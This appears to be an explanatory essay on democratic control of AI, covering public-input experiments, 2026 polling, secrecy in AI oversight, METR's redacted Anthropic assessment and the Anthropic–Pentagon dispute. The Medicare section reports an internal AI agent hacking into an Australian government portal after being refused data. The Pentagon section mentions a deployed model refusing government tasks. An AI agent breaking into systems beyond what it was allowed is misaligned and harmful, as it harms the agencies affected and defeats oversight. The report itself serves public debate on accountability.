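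Bachmann and colleagues propose using social choice theory, the mathematical study of methods for combining individual preferences into collective decisions, throughout the development of AI. The theory provides precise criteria for comparing voting rules, but people still have to judge which criteria matter most. They can choose the rule before they know which policy it will favour, as most legislatures do, so that nobody picks a rule to get a particular result. A defender of democracy can also concede that no procedure is neutral and still point out that losing voters can try to change the procedure, unlike people whom experts exclude.

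### Binding oneself in advance

Another answer to the worry that limits defeat democracy is that a people may limit itself, as it can through a constitution. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster discussed how Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The ropes served a purpose he had chosen in advance. A parliament that expects pressure to publish a dangerous model could likewise pass a law now that makes it wait for safety tests. If the regulator later refuses a release that parliament wants, it is enforcing parliament's own earlier decision.

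Elster became more doubtful about applying the idea of self-binding to politics. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he stressed that a society is not one person, and that people who write constitutions often mean to bind their opponents or successors instead of themselves. They also tend to write them during crises, so frightened people may bind calmer ones. A constitutional ban on open weights, passed the week after a cyberattack, could have both faults.

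Waldron raised a different problem in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Judges must interpret the limits that a people places on itself, and citizens may reasonably disagree with their interpretation. A people that binds itself to a vague principle has in effect agreed to obey whoever applies it. This matters for AI because laws vary in how much they leave to interpretation. A rule against publishing any model shown by a specified test to help people make nerve agents leaves the regulator little to interpret, while a rule against "unacceptable" models lets the regulator decide almost entirely for itself which models to prohibit.

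Ulysses also wanted his sailors to untie him once the ship had passed the Sirens. A parliament is most like him when it sets a precise limit that binds its own members and that expires or comes up for renewal before the next election. If it wants a longer limit, it could let a later parliament repeal it by voting twice, a few months apart, so that people who never agreed to the limit are not bound permanently.

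## Whether the public can judge questions about AI well

People who would take decisions about AI away from the public usually argue either that most people know too little about AI to decide well, or that they would choose something unsafe, such as faster releases with fewer tests. Evidence against one argument may not answer the other, because how much people know about AI does not determine how cautious they are. Critics of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, point out that even if experts judge better, it does not follow that they should rule. Proof that experts judge better would still strengthen the case for delegating decisions to them.

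### Experiments with public input

In the best-known early experiment, Collective Constitutional AI (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules an AI model should follow. The participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on short statements and add their own. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Polis then found two groups among them, based on how they had voted.

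Anthropic favoured statements that both groups supported, which can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose one group contains 80% of the participants and the other 20%. A statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller one has 78% support overall, while a statement supported by 70% of each group has 70%. A rule that multiplies the two groups' levels of support would rank the second statement higher, at 0.49 against 0.27. Such a rule stops a large group from simply outvoting a small one, but it also discards whatever the groups disagree about. For example, participants were split on whether a model should put individual liberty before collective welfare, and the final list left that question out.

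About half of the ideas on the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's own rules. The company trained one model on each list. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who compared their answers found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model with the public's rules showed less bias on a test covering nine characteristics, such as age and disability. Public input therefore didn't visibly harm the model, but few people would oppose most of the rules that made the public's list, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the public would settle a hard conflict.

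Ovadya and colleagues place this experiment at level 1 of their scale at most. They say Anthropic could have reached level 2 by setting rules in advance for merging, rewording and rejecting statements, and level 3 by binding itself to adopt the result. Only one clause, about responding well to people with disabilities, reached a deployed model, and that was because Anthropic chose to include it.

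OpenAI tried another method in 2025. It asked more than 1,000 people from several countries to rank four possible model answers to each request on a contested subject, and to explain their rankings. A model then ranked the same answers by following OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The two rankings mostly agreed. Where they didn't, staff drafted changes to the document and decided which ones to adopt. They declined to allow more political content tailored to particular audiences, because of the risk of targeted persuasion on a large scale, and postponed a change that would have allowed erotica for adults. On those points the participants wanted fewer restrictions than the company, which gives the second complaint some support. OpenAI chose the questions and could reject any of the participants' preferences, so this too was level 1.

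The Collective Intelligence Project also runs the Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys in which about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer open questions about AI and rate one another's answers. In 2025, participants tended to trust chatbots more than the companies that make them. The surveys include people from countries that most company experiments leave out, but not people without internet access. The results are not binding, and the series reaches level 1 only when a company or government uses them.

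Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls give people time to learn about and debate a question before they answer it. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 residents, chosen by lot, for three weekends to advise on Europe's AI policy. In late 2025, Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a forum for several technology companies, including Meta and Microsoft, where members of the public in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. Participants were more willing to accept agents for low-risk tasks than for medical or financial ones. Both processes produced advice, which is level 1, the same level Ovadya and colleagues give Meta's earlier Community Forums.

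No binding decision depended on these people's answers. They might take more care if one did, but lobbyists would also have more reason to influence them. Ovadya and colleagues warn against giving a process more power than its quality justifies. They would check, among other things, whether the participants represent the public and have the information they need, and whether the process can withstand manipulation. A company could limit the risk by binding itself for only two years.

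### What Americans want from AI policy

In 2026, polls in the United States showed the public favoring caution about AI rather than unsafe policies. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76% of the 2,980 Americans in an October USC Annenberg survey thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. In a September AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). In May, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 40% of registered voters thought it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation and 37% thought it very urgent.

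In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of adults said companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Austin does not quote the questions, and the pause, as described, combines two proposals, so someone with no view about dangerous models might support it because she fears that data centres will raise her electricity bill.

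The companies have been less cautious in practice. They kept releasing stronger models throughout 2026, and Sam Altman argued for accepting some harm in return for AI's benefits. But their leaders' statements have sometimes been closer to public opinion. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that some of them called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Trump resisted one for fear of helping China. Castro names Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, among those who backed calls for greater caution. On this question, giving the public more control would probably have produced more safety rules.

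Experts as a group don't want less regulation of AI than the public does. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,000 American adults and about 1,000 AI experts found that the experts were far more hopeful about AI's effects. Yet 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

The polls are strong evidence against the claim that voters would trade safety for speed, but they don't show whether voters can tell a dangerous system from a safe one. Someone who wants to slow down every new technology, for example, will be right about a dangerous model and wrong about a good cancer test, without having assessed either.

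Many people seem happy to delegate that judgement. Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 68% supported a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before wide release. The institute favours stricter regulation, so its choice of questions deserves some suspicion, but Quinnipiac's result supports the same conclusion. Both proposals involve delegation, which is difficult without a body that people would trust. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 39% of AP-NORC's respondents thought that neither party could do a good job on AI. On data centre development, 71% of USC Annenberg's respondents had no trust in big technology companies, and 59% had none in the national government.

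### The midterms and a proposed ban

These worries were campaign issues in the congressional elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses. Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. The newsletter Transformer concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI probably decided few contests, apart from some local races and ballot measures. Still, campaign groups that favoured AI safety did well and the industry's groups did badly. Transformer now thinks strong AI legislation is much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

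An election is a poor way to find out how strict an AI law the public wants, because people may vote for the same Democrat over food prices or over chatbots. A local ballot measure on a data centre shows more clearly what voters want, but only about that data centre.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the bill would also cover existing systems.

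When pollsters offered milder options, most people chose something short of the pause. Quinnipiac gave four options for the pace of development, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a similar preference for slowing AI over stopping it. The ban on superintelligence may be more popular than the pause. In a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, 64% thought that nobody should ever develop it, or not until it was proven safe. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. A person who wants development to slow down but not stop could consistently support this narrower ban.

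### How much the answers depend on the question

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026. In all of them, more people had a negative view of AI than a positive one, but the size of the gap depended on the question. Pew asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Of these, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer Pew offered. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% answered harm and 34% good. Both questions were reasonable, but the positive share was almost four times as large in Quinnipiac's survey as in Pew's.

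A poll's margin of error does not cover this problem. The usual 95% margin for a simple random sample of 2,140 people, the size of AP-NORC's survey, is 2.1 percentage points. AP-NORC gives a margin of 2.9 points because adjusting answers to match the population reduces precision. Results can differ between surveys by much more than this. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported in the same month that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, 14 points below AP-NORC's figure for all adults. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, against 76% in USC Annenberg's survey. A legislator could safely conclude that most people want more regulation, but shouldn't rely on the exact percentage.

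Poll results also depend on how pollsters find their respondents. Roser leaves out polls of people who sign up online because these polls can give very inaccurate results. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the same question to a panel recruited at random. Experiments on AI values that rely on online volunteers may have the same weakness.

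It is sensible for people to change their answer when the proposal changes. Chalfant (2026), in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds*, reports that support for statewide bans on new data centres softens if companies commit to paying the related electricity costs and reducing local environmental damage. Other changes are harder to defend. In American surveys in the 1980s, more than 60% thought the country spent too little on "assistance to the poor", but about a quarter or fewer thought so when the question mentioned "welfare". A city could similarly get quite different answers about the same fraud detector depending on whether it asked residents about catching welfare cheats or investigating poor families.

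Someone could deliberately manipulate how the public's values are measured. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, examines AI systems designed to follow society's combined values. Their designers must decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. A dishonest designer could count only allies, ask loaded questions, or group people to favour their own side, as politicians do when they gerrymander electoral districts. A company that surveys the public about its own model therefore has a conflict of interest, and an independent body should preferably write the questions.

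### Thin knowledge and persuasive AI

Americans have known little about AI. In a Pew quiz in late 2022, only 30% recognised all six examples of everyday AI use. Two years later, Gallup found that nearly everyone had used a product with AI features in the previous week, but 64% did not realise it. People also give opinions on subjects they know nothing about. In the late 1970s, researchers in Cincinnati asked residents about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion.

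However, ignorance does not seem to explain the demand for regulation. In USC Annenberg's survey, 73% of people who use AI every day thought the government was doing too little, close to the 76% of people who never use it. This is only weak evidence that the demand comes from understanding AI, because using a chatbot doesn't teach anyone how to test one for dangerous abilities.

People can learn when they have a reason to. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, draw on studies in which people who deliberated gained factual knowledge, moderated their views and became more willing to accept decisions they had not wanted. But a citizens' assembly usually has only 50 to 200 members, so most of the public learns nothing from it. A small assembly can also miss the people with most at stake. If 2% of a city's residents claim disability benefit,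 a purely random assembly of 60 has about a 30% chance of including none of them (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.3). Organisers can avoid this by reserving places for them.

Enríquez and colleagues want AI to help far more people deliberate by summarising thousands of contributions, translating between languages and keeping discussions civil, while participants draw their own conclusions. An experiment by Google DeepMind gives some grounds for hope. A model wrote statements meant to express the common ground within groups of British participants. The participants preferred these to statements by human mediators, and the groups ended up less divided.

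The same tools could also push people towards a conclusion. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that language models flatter their users, lean towards Western values and tend to underrepresent minority views in summaries. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with 19 models. Training the models to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive, and the methods that increased persuasion most tended to reduce their accuracy. If millions of voters consult the same model, their mistakes are no longer independent, so a large majority is much weaker evidence that they are right, as in the newspaper example for Condorcet's theorem. Members of parliament and regulators use these models too, so this problem is a reason to leave a decision to them only if they can check a model's answers better than the public can.

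### Where to delegate and where to ask the public

The evidence favours delegating the testing of dangerous models. Large majorities want an independent check, and very few people could carry it out themselves. A legislature can rely on polls when deciding whether to create a testing body, but not when deciding how much risk the body should accept, because the answers shift too much with the wording. Bachmann and colleagues make a similar distinction about system design. They consider the details of a model's architecture too specialised for most people to decide directly, but note that people may care how biased, explainable or environmentally damaging the resulting system is. Advocacy groups or regulators with technical staff could represent those preferences.

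The evidence favours public participation when a decision depends on values and a company would otherwise make it alone. Anthropic's experiment suggests that rules chosen by the public need not make a model less capable, and OpenAI's experiment revealed disagreements that its staff then had to address. Deliberation seems better suited to such decisions than an ordinary poll. In the invented city, an assembly of claimants and other residents could spend a weekend studying the statisticians' figures before deciding how many false accusations to accept for each extra cheat caught. If the assembly was representative and well informed, the council could bind itself to the decision for two years, which would be level 3. An open online vote on the same question would be cheaper, but the council could not tell how many voters had considered the figures and how many had repeated what a chatbot told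 them.

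## Whether secret or expert control can stay answerable to the public

A parliament that delegates a decision keeps control only if it can find out what its experts are doing. But some of the work people most want to delegate has to be kept secret. If a testing body published the prompts that got a nerve-agent recipe out of a model, anyone could use them. The public then needs a way to hold the experts accountable without seeing their work.

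### Secrecy that the public can judge

Citizens of a democracy should be able to judge its policies, but some policies stop working once they are public. The political theorist Dennis Thompson concluded in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that a government may keep a policy secret only if the public can judge the decision to keep it secret. Voters can debate whether the police should use unmarked cars, for example, without learning the number plates.

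Elections can't hold officials to account unless voters know something about what those officials have done. As the political theorist Rahul Sagar points out in *On combating the abuse of state secrecy*, the case for elections as a check on leaders assumes that voters, or the leaders' rivals, have the information they need to judge performance.

Legal scholars distinguish shallow secrets from deep ones. A secret is shallow if people know that something is hidden but not what it is, as with a blacked-out paragraph, and deep if they don't know that anything is hidden. Thompson's standard can allow shallow secrets but not deep ones. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (2017) argues that secrecy need not compromise democracy at all, because duties of transparency can coexist with permission to act in private. Juries, for example, deliberate in private and announce their verdict in public.

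Whether secrecy about AI meets Thompson's standard depends on who sees the hidden material, who chose what to hide, and who can impose consequences if something is wrong.

### Europe's non-public register

The EU's AI Act requires developers to register most high-risk AI systems in a database, and public bodies to register their use of them. Anyone can search most of the database, but entries about policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national supervisors, such as data protection authorities, can open.

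Entries in the secure section also omit the description of what data a system uses and how it works, and the summary that public bodies normally add of its likely effects on fundamental rights. A supervisor who wants to know why a border agency's software flags some travellers has to request the documents separately. If the agency built the software itself, the documents stay on its premises, and only the supervisor's security-cleared staff may read them. Supervisors can order an agency to correct a system or stop using it, but each country decides whether supervisors may fine a public body.

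The European Parliament and the member states' governments chose this secrecy in a published law, so voters can object to it. That meets Thompson's standard in general terms, but the law hides more than its purpose requires. A smuggler could use a list of the signs that border software looks for, but would gain little from knowing that a country runs six such systems instead of two. Voters need that number to tell whether the police and border agencies are using more AI. For real-time face recognition, the Act already requires the Commission to publish yearly reports with combined figures and no sensitive operational details. The Act could require similar reports for the secure section.

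### Redactions under California's SB 53

California legislators set the permitted reasons for secrecy and let companies decide when they apply. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

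Readers therefore know that something was redacted and roughly why. But the company initially decides whether a passage is a trade secret, and nobody outside the company has to approve the redaction or see the redacted text. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold. The attorney general could presumably demand the unredacted documents in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect wrongdoing.

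Random checks would solve part of this problem. Suppose a company makes 100 redactions in a year, and five of them hide embarrassing findings that are not trade secrets. An official who picked 20 at random and read the originals would have about a 68% chance of finding at least one of the five. The company would therefore run a real risk of getting caught if it misused redactions, and the official would read only a fifth of the redacted passages.

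SB 53 also gives officials some information that the public doesn't get. Large developers must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California's public records law doesn't apply to these summaries, so voters depend on the office to notice a problem and act on it.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

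The most consequential redactions of 2026 came from a private agreement. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research from August to October. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements of training. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

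METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence was a score combining many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If AI helps to build its successors ever faster, legislators have less time to respond to each one.

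Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and, according to METR, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept control of its conclusions, and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even so, Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

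Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If fast AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would make the danger worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a particular redaction serves. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, gave both reasons when he defended them.

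This kind of work does not always require heavy redaction. Earlier in the year, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that, except where noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since evidence that an agent misbehaves is probably less useful to a competitor than evidence about how to train models faster.

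The Anthropic assessment also shows that an outsider with access can correct a company's public account. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. A private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Without METR, the public would have had only the milder version, but the correction did not come until November.

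METR can't punish anyone, and Anthropic could decline to invite it back. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would otherwise have been no report. That is a fair defence of what METR agreed to, because a company may refuse access to a voluntary inspector who insists on publishing everything. The defence doesn't apply to an inspector with a legal right of access, and Mowshowitz also backs a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

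### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan centred on independent audits and "robust internal controls", and concludes that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

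The commitments leave the audits to the companies' boards. The directors and the auditors they hire would see the confidential material, and the company would decide how much of it to publish. The commitments are voluntary, and they give nobody outside the company the power to punish it for breaking them. President Trump called them "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), but Americans can go to court when officials violate the Constitution.

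When Trump was asked about enforcement of AI companies' voluntary accord on standards, he answered, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a motive to expose one another, but they can't police what they keep secret from each other. Anthropic, for example, redacted METR's report specifically to keep information from other developers.

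An audit that a board commissions can still be useful. The boards of listed companies also choose their financial auditors, and investors rely on the results. But the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 showed the limits of this arrangement. The year before, Enron had paid its auditor more for consulting than for auditing. In response, Congress created a public body to inspect auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. The AI commitments include a private audit, but no public body to inspect the auditors and no criminal penalties for false certification.

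### The Medicare breach

Under all these arrangements, the public at least knows that something is hidden. Australia had no such warning when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. The agent, which was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

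The breach happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later, after reviewing billions of the company's training and evaluation runs. OpenAI took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation first, and now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

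The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026). The government was also slow. Staff took almost 36 hours to open OpenAI's email about the breach, and the prime minister's office did not hear about the breach until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

For twelve weeks this was a deep secret. Neither Parliament nor Services Australia knew about it, so Parliament could not demand documents and the agency could not repair the flaw. A reporting deadline might have helped, though better redaction rules would not have. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A 15-day limit starting on 12 August would have brought the news forward by two weeks. However, the law probably would not cover this breach, because its definition concentrates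 on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. The reports also go to officials in California, who may not be the ones whose website an agent has attacked. A deadline that starts on discovery also cannot shorten the first eight weeks. That would require companies to monitor their agents while they run.

Once the breach was public, Australia's institutions worked better. Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence, and the minister tabled almost 100 pages of it in November. The government set up a taskforce and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Voters can now judge how OpenAI and their own government acted, though too late to affect what either did in the summer.

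### Inspectors and committees in place of the public

Defenders of secret or expert control can reply that the public doesn't have to see a secret if people it trusts can. Inspectors with security clearance could read what a company redacts, and elected legislators could question the inspectors in private. Democracies have overseen their intelligence agencies this way for decades, with mixed results.

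The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz observed in 1984 that the US Congress seldom goes looking for problems in government agencies. It mostly waits for "fire alarms", which are complaints from citizens, journalists and interest groups. Secrecy prevents most of those complaints, so legislators have to look for problems themselves. In *Eyes on Spies* (2011), Amy Zegart argued that they have little reason to, because overseeing intelligence wins few votes. The incentive may be stronger for AI, which was an issue in the 2026 midterms, but a legislator still can't campaign on a discovery she has to keep secret.

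Congress created its permanent intelligence committees in the 1970s, after a Senate inquiry revealed CIA assassination plots and the FBI's spying on Martin Luther King. It also set up a special court to approve surveillance. From 1979 to 2012 that court rejected 11 of more than 33,900 applications. This figure understates the court's scrutiny because it leaves out applications that the judges required the government to change. When the court counted these over three months in 2013, they made up about a quarter of applications.

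The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's approval of the bulk collection of Americans' phone records is harder to defend. Its judges authorised the programme from 2006, and the congressional intelligence committees knew about it. Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate committee, warned in 2011 that Americans would be "stunned" when they learned how the government interpreted the Patriot Act, but secrecy rules prevented him from explaining why. The public found out in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked the details. An independent federal board later found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it.

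The overseers had what they needed to stop the programme, but it continued until someone broke the law and told the public. The programme also failed Thompson's test. Voters could read and debate the statute, but the government kept its interpretation secret, so the policy they debated was not the one in force. The same could happen with a published AI safety framework if a company privately adopted a loose reading of its thresholds.

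The Senate committee did better when it investigated the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of the agency's records. Its 2014 summary found that the CIA had given Congress and the White House inaccurate accounts of how brutal the methods were and how well they worked. Earlier briefings had not revealed this. But the inquiry took five years, began after the worst abuses were over, and led to a dispute in which the CIA admitted that its employees had improperly searched computers used by the committee's staff.

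Both cases suggest that legislators need original documents, staff who can understand them, and some way to alert the public. In the METR case, a committee of the British House of Commons is now trying to get the documents. Its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026). White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off". Byrne replied the same day, in a letter with the same title (2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and arguing that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material, but doesn't rule out showing it to a committee in confidence.

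Byrne has the better argument on this point. Other developers would gain from the redacted evidence only if it leaked. Anthropic has some reason to fear that, since in 2018 another Commons committee published about 250 pages of internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed. The committee could reduce the risk by reading the report in a secure room and taking no copies. Its members would also need technical help, which could come from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that already works with Anthropic on its models.

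If Anthropic still refuses, the committee can formally order a witness to produce papers, but the Commons can do little to punish anyone who disobeys. In 2019 the House found the political strategist Dominic Cummings in contempt for ignoring a committee's summons and admonished him, but he was working in Downing Street within months. The US Congress has more power over an American company and can back a subpoena with criminal penalties, though a majority has to be willing to use that power.

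A legislature that wanted inspectors to oversee AI effectively on the public's behalf could give them all, by law, the best term METR had, which was the right to say publicly which of its conclusions rested on evidence that readers were not allowed to see. Wyden could not tell voters what was wrong. The law could let companies redact the evidence but not the inspector's verdict.

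## Whether a company may refuse an elected government: Anthropic and the Pentagon

When Anthropic refused to give a House of Commons committee the full METR report, the committee could do little about it. The US Department of Defense had much more power to act when the company turned it down nine months earlier. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic ruled out two uses, and both sides claimed to be defending democracy. The government responded to the refusal by trying to cut the company off from federal agencies and military contractors.

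### From a contract clause to a blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). These terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks its targets without a human decision. The Pentagon accepted the terms and in July 2025 awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million.

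That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers whose products might let someone sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat assumed that the military needed Claude, even though the first treated it as too dangerous to use.

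Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. His formal letter reached the company on 4 March. That morning, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

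OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said that existing law and its own technical safeguards would prevent mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After criticism, it added wording against deliberately spying on Americans. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. The two contracts differed mainly in who would settle a doubtful case. Anthropic's terms could forbid a lawful use, whereas OpenAI's limits depended largely on laws and policies that the government interprets.

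The Pentagon had other AI suppliers. In August it added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to a portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). By September it expected to move all its classified AI work off Claude within weeks (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

### Two courts disagree

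Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation made under the other law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

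The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement. Lin applied a 2010 law about the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, to disrupt its use. A supplier that openly trains its model to refuse some tasks fits the 2018 wording more easily. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's words point to a different kind of threat. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, also thought the law did not authorise the Pentagon's action.

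The judges also disagreed about how much power Anthropic has over Claude. Michael had warned that the company could disable the model mid-operation. Lin found that Anthropic cannot alter the model or switch it off once it is deployed. The refusals discussed in her ruling came from the ordinary commercial version, which a public health agency had been using. The Washington majority was more worried about future versions, and held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon reduces this risk by testing each new model before approving it, but the tests cannot reveal a refusal that nobody thought to test for.

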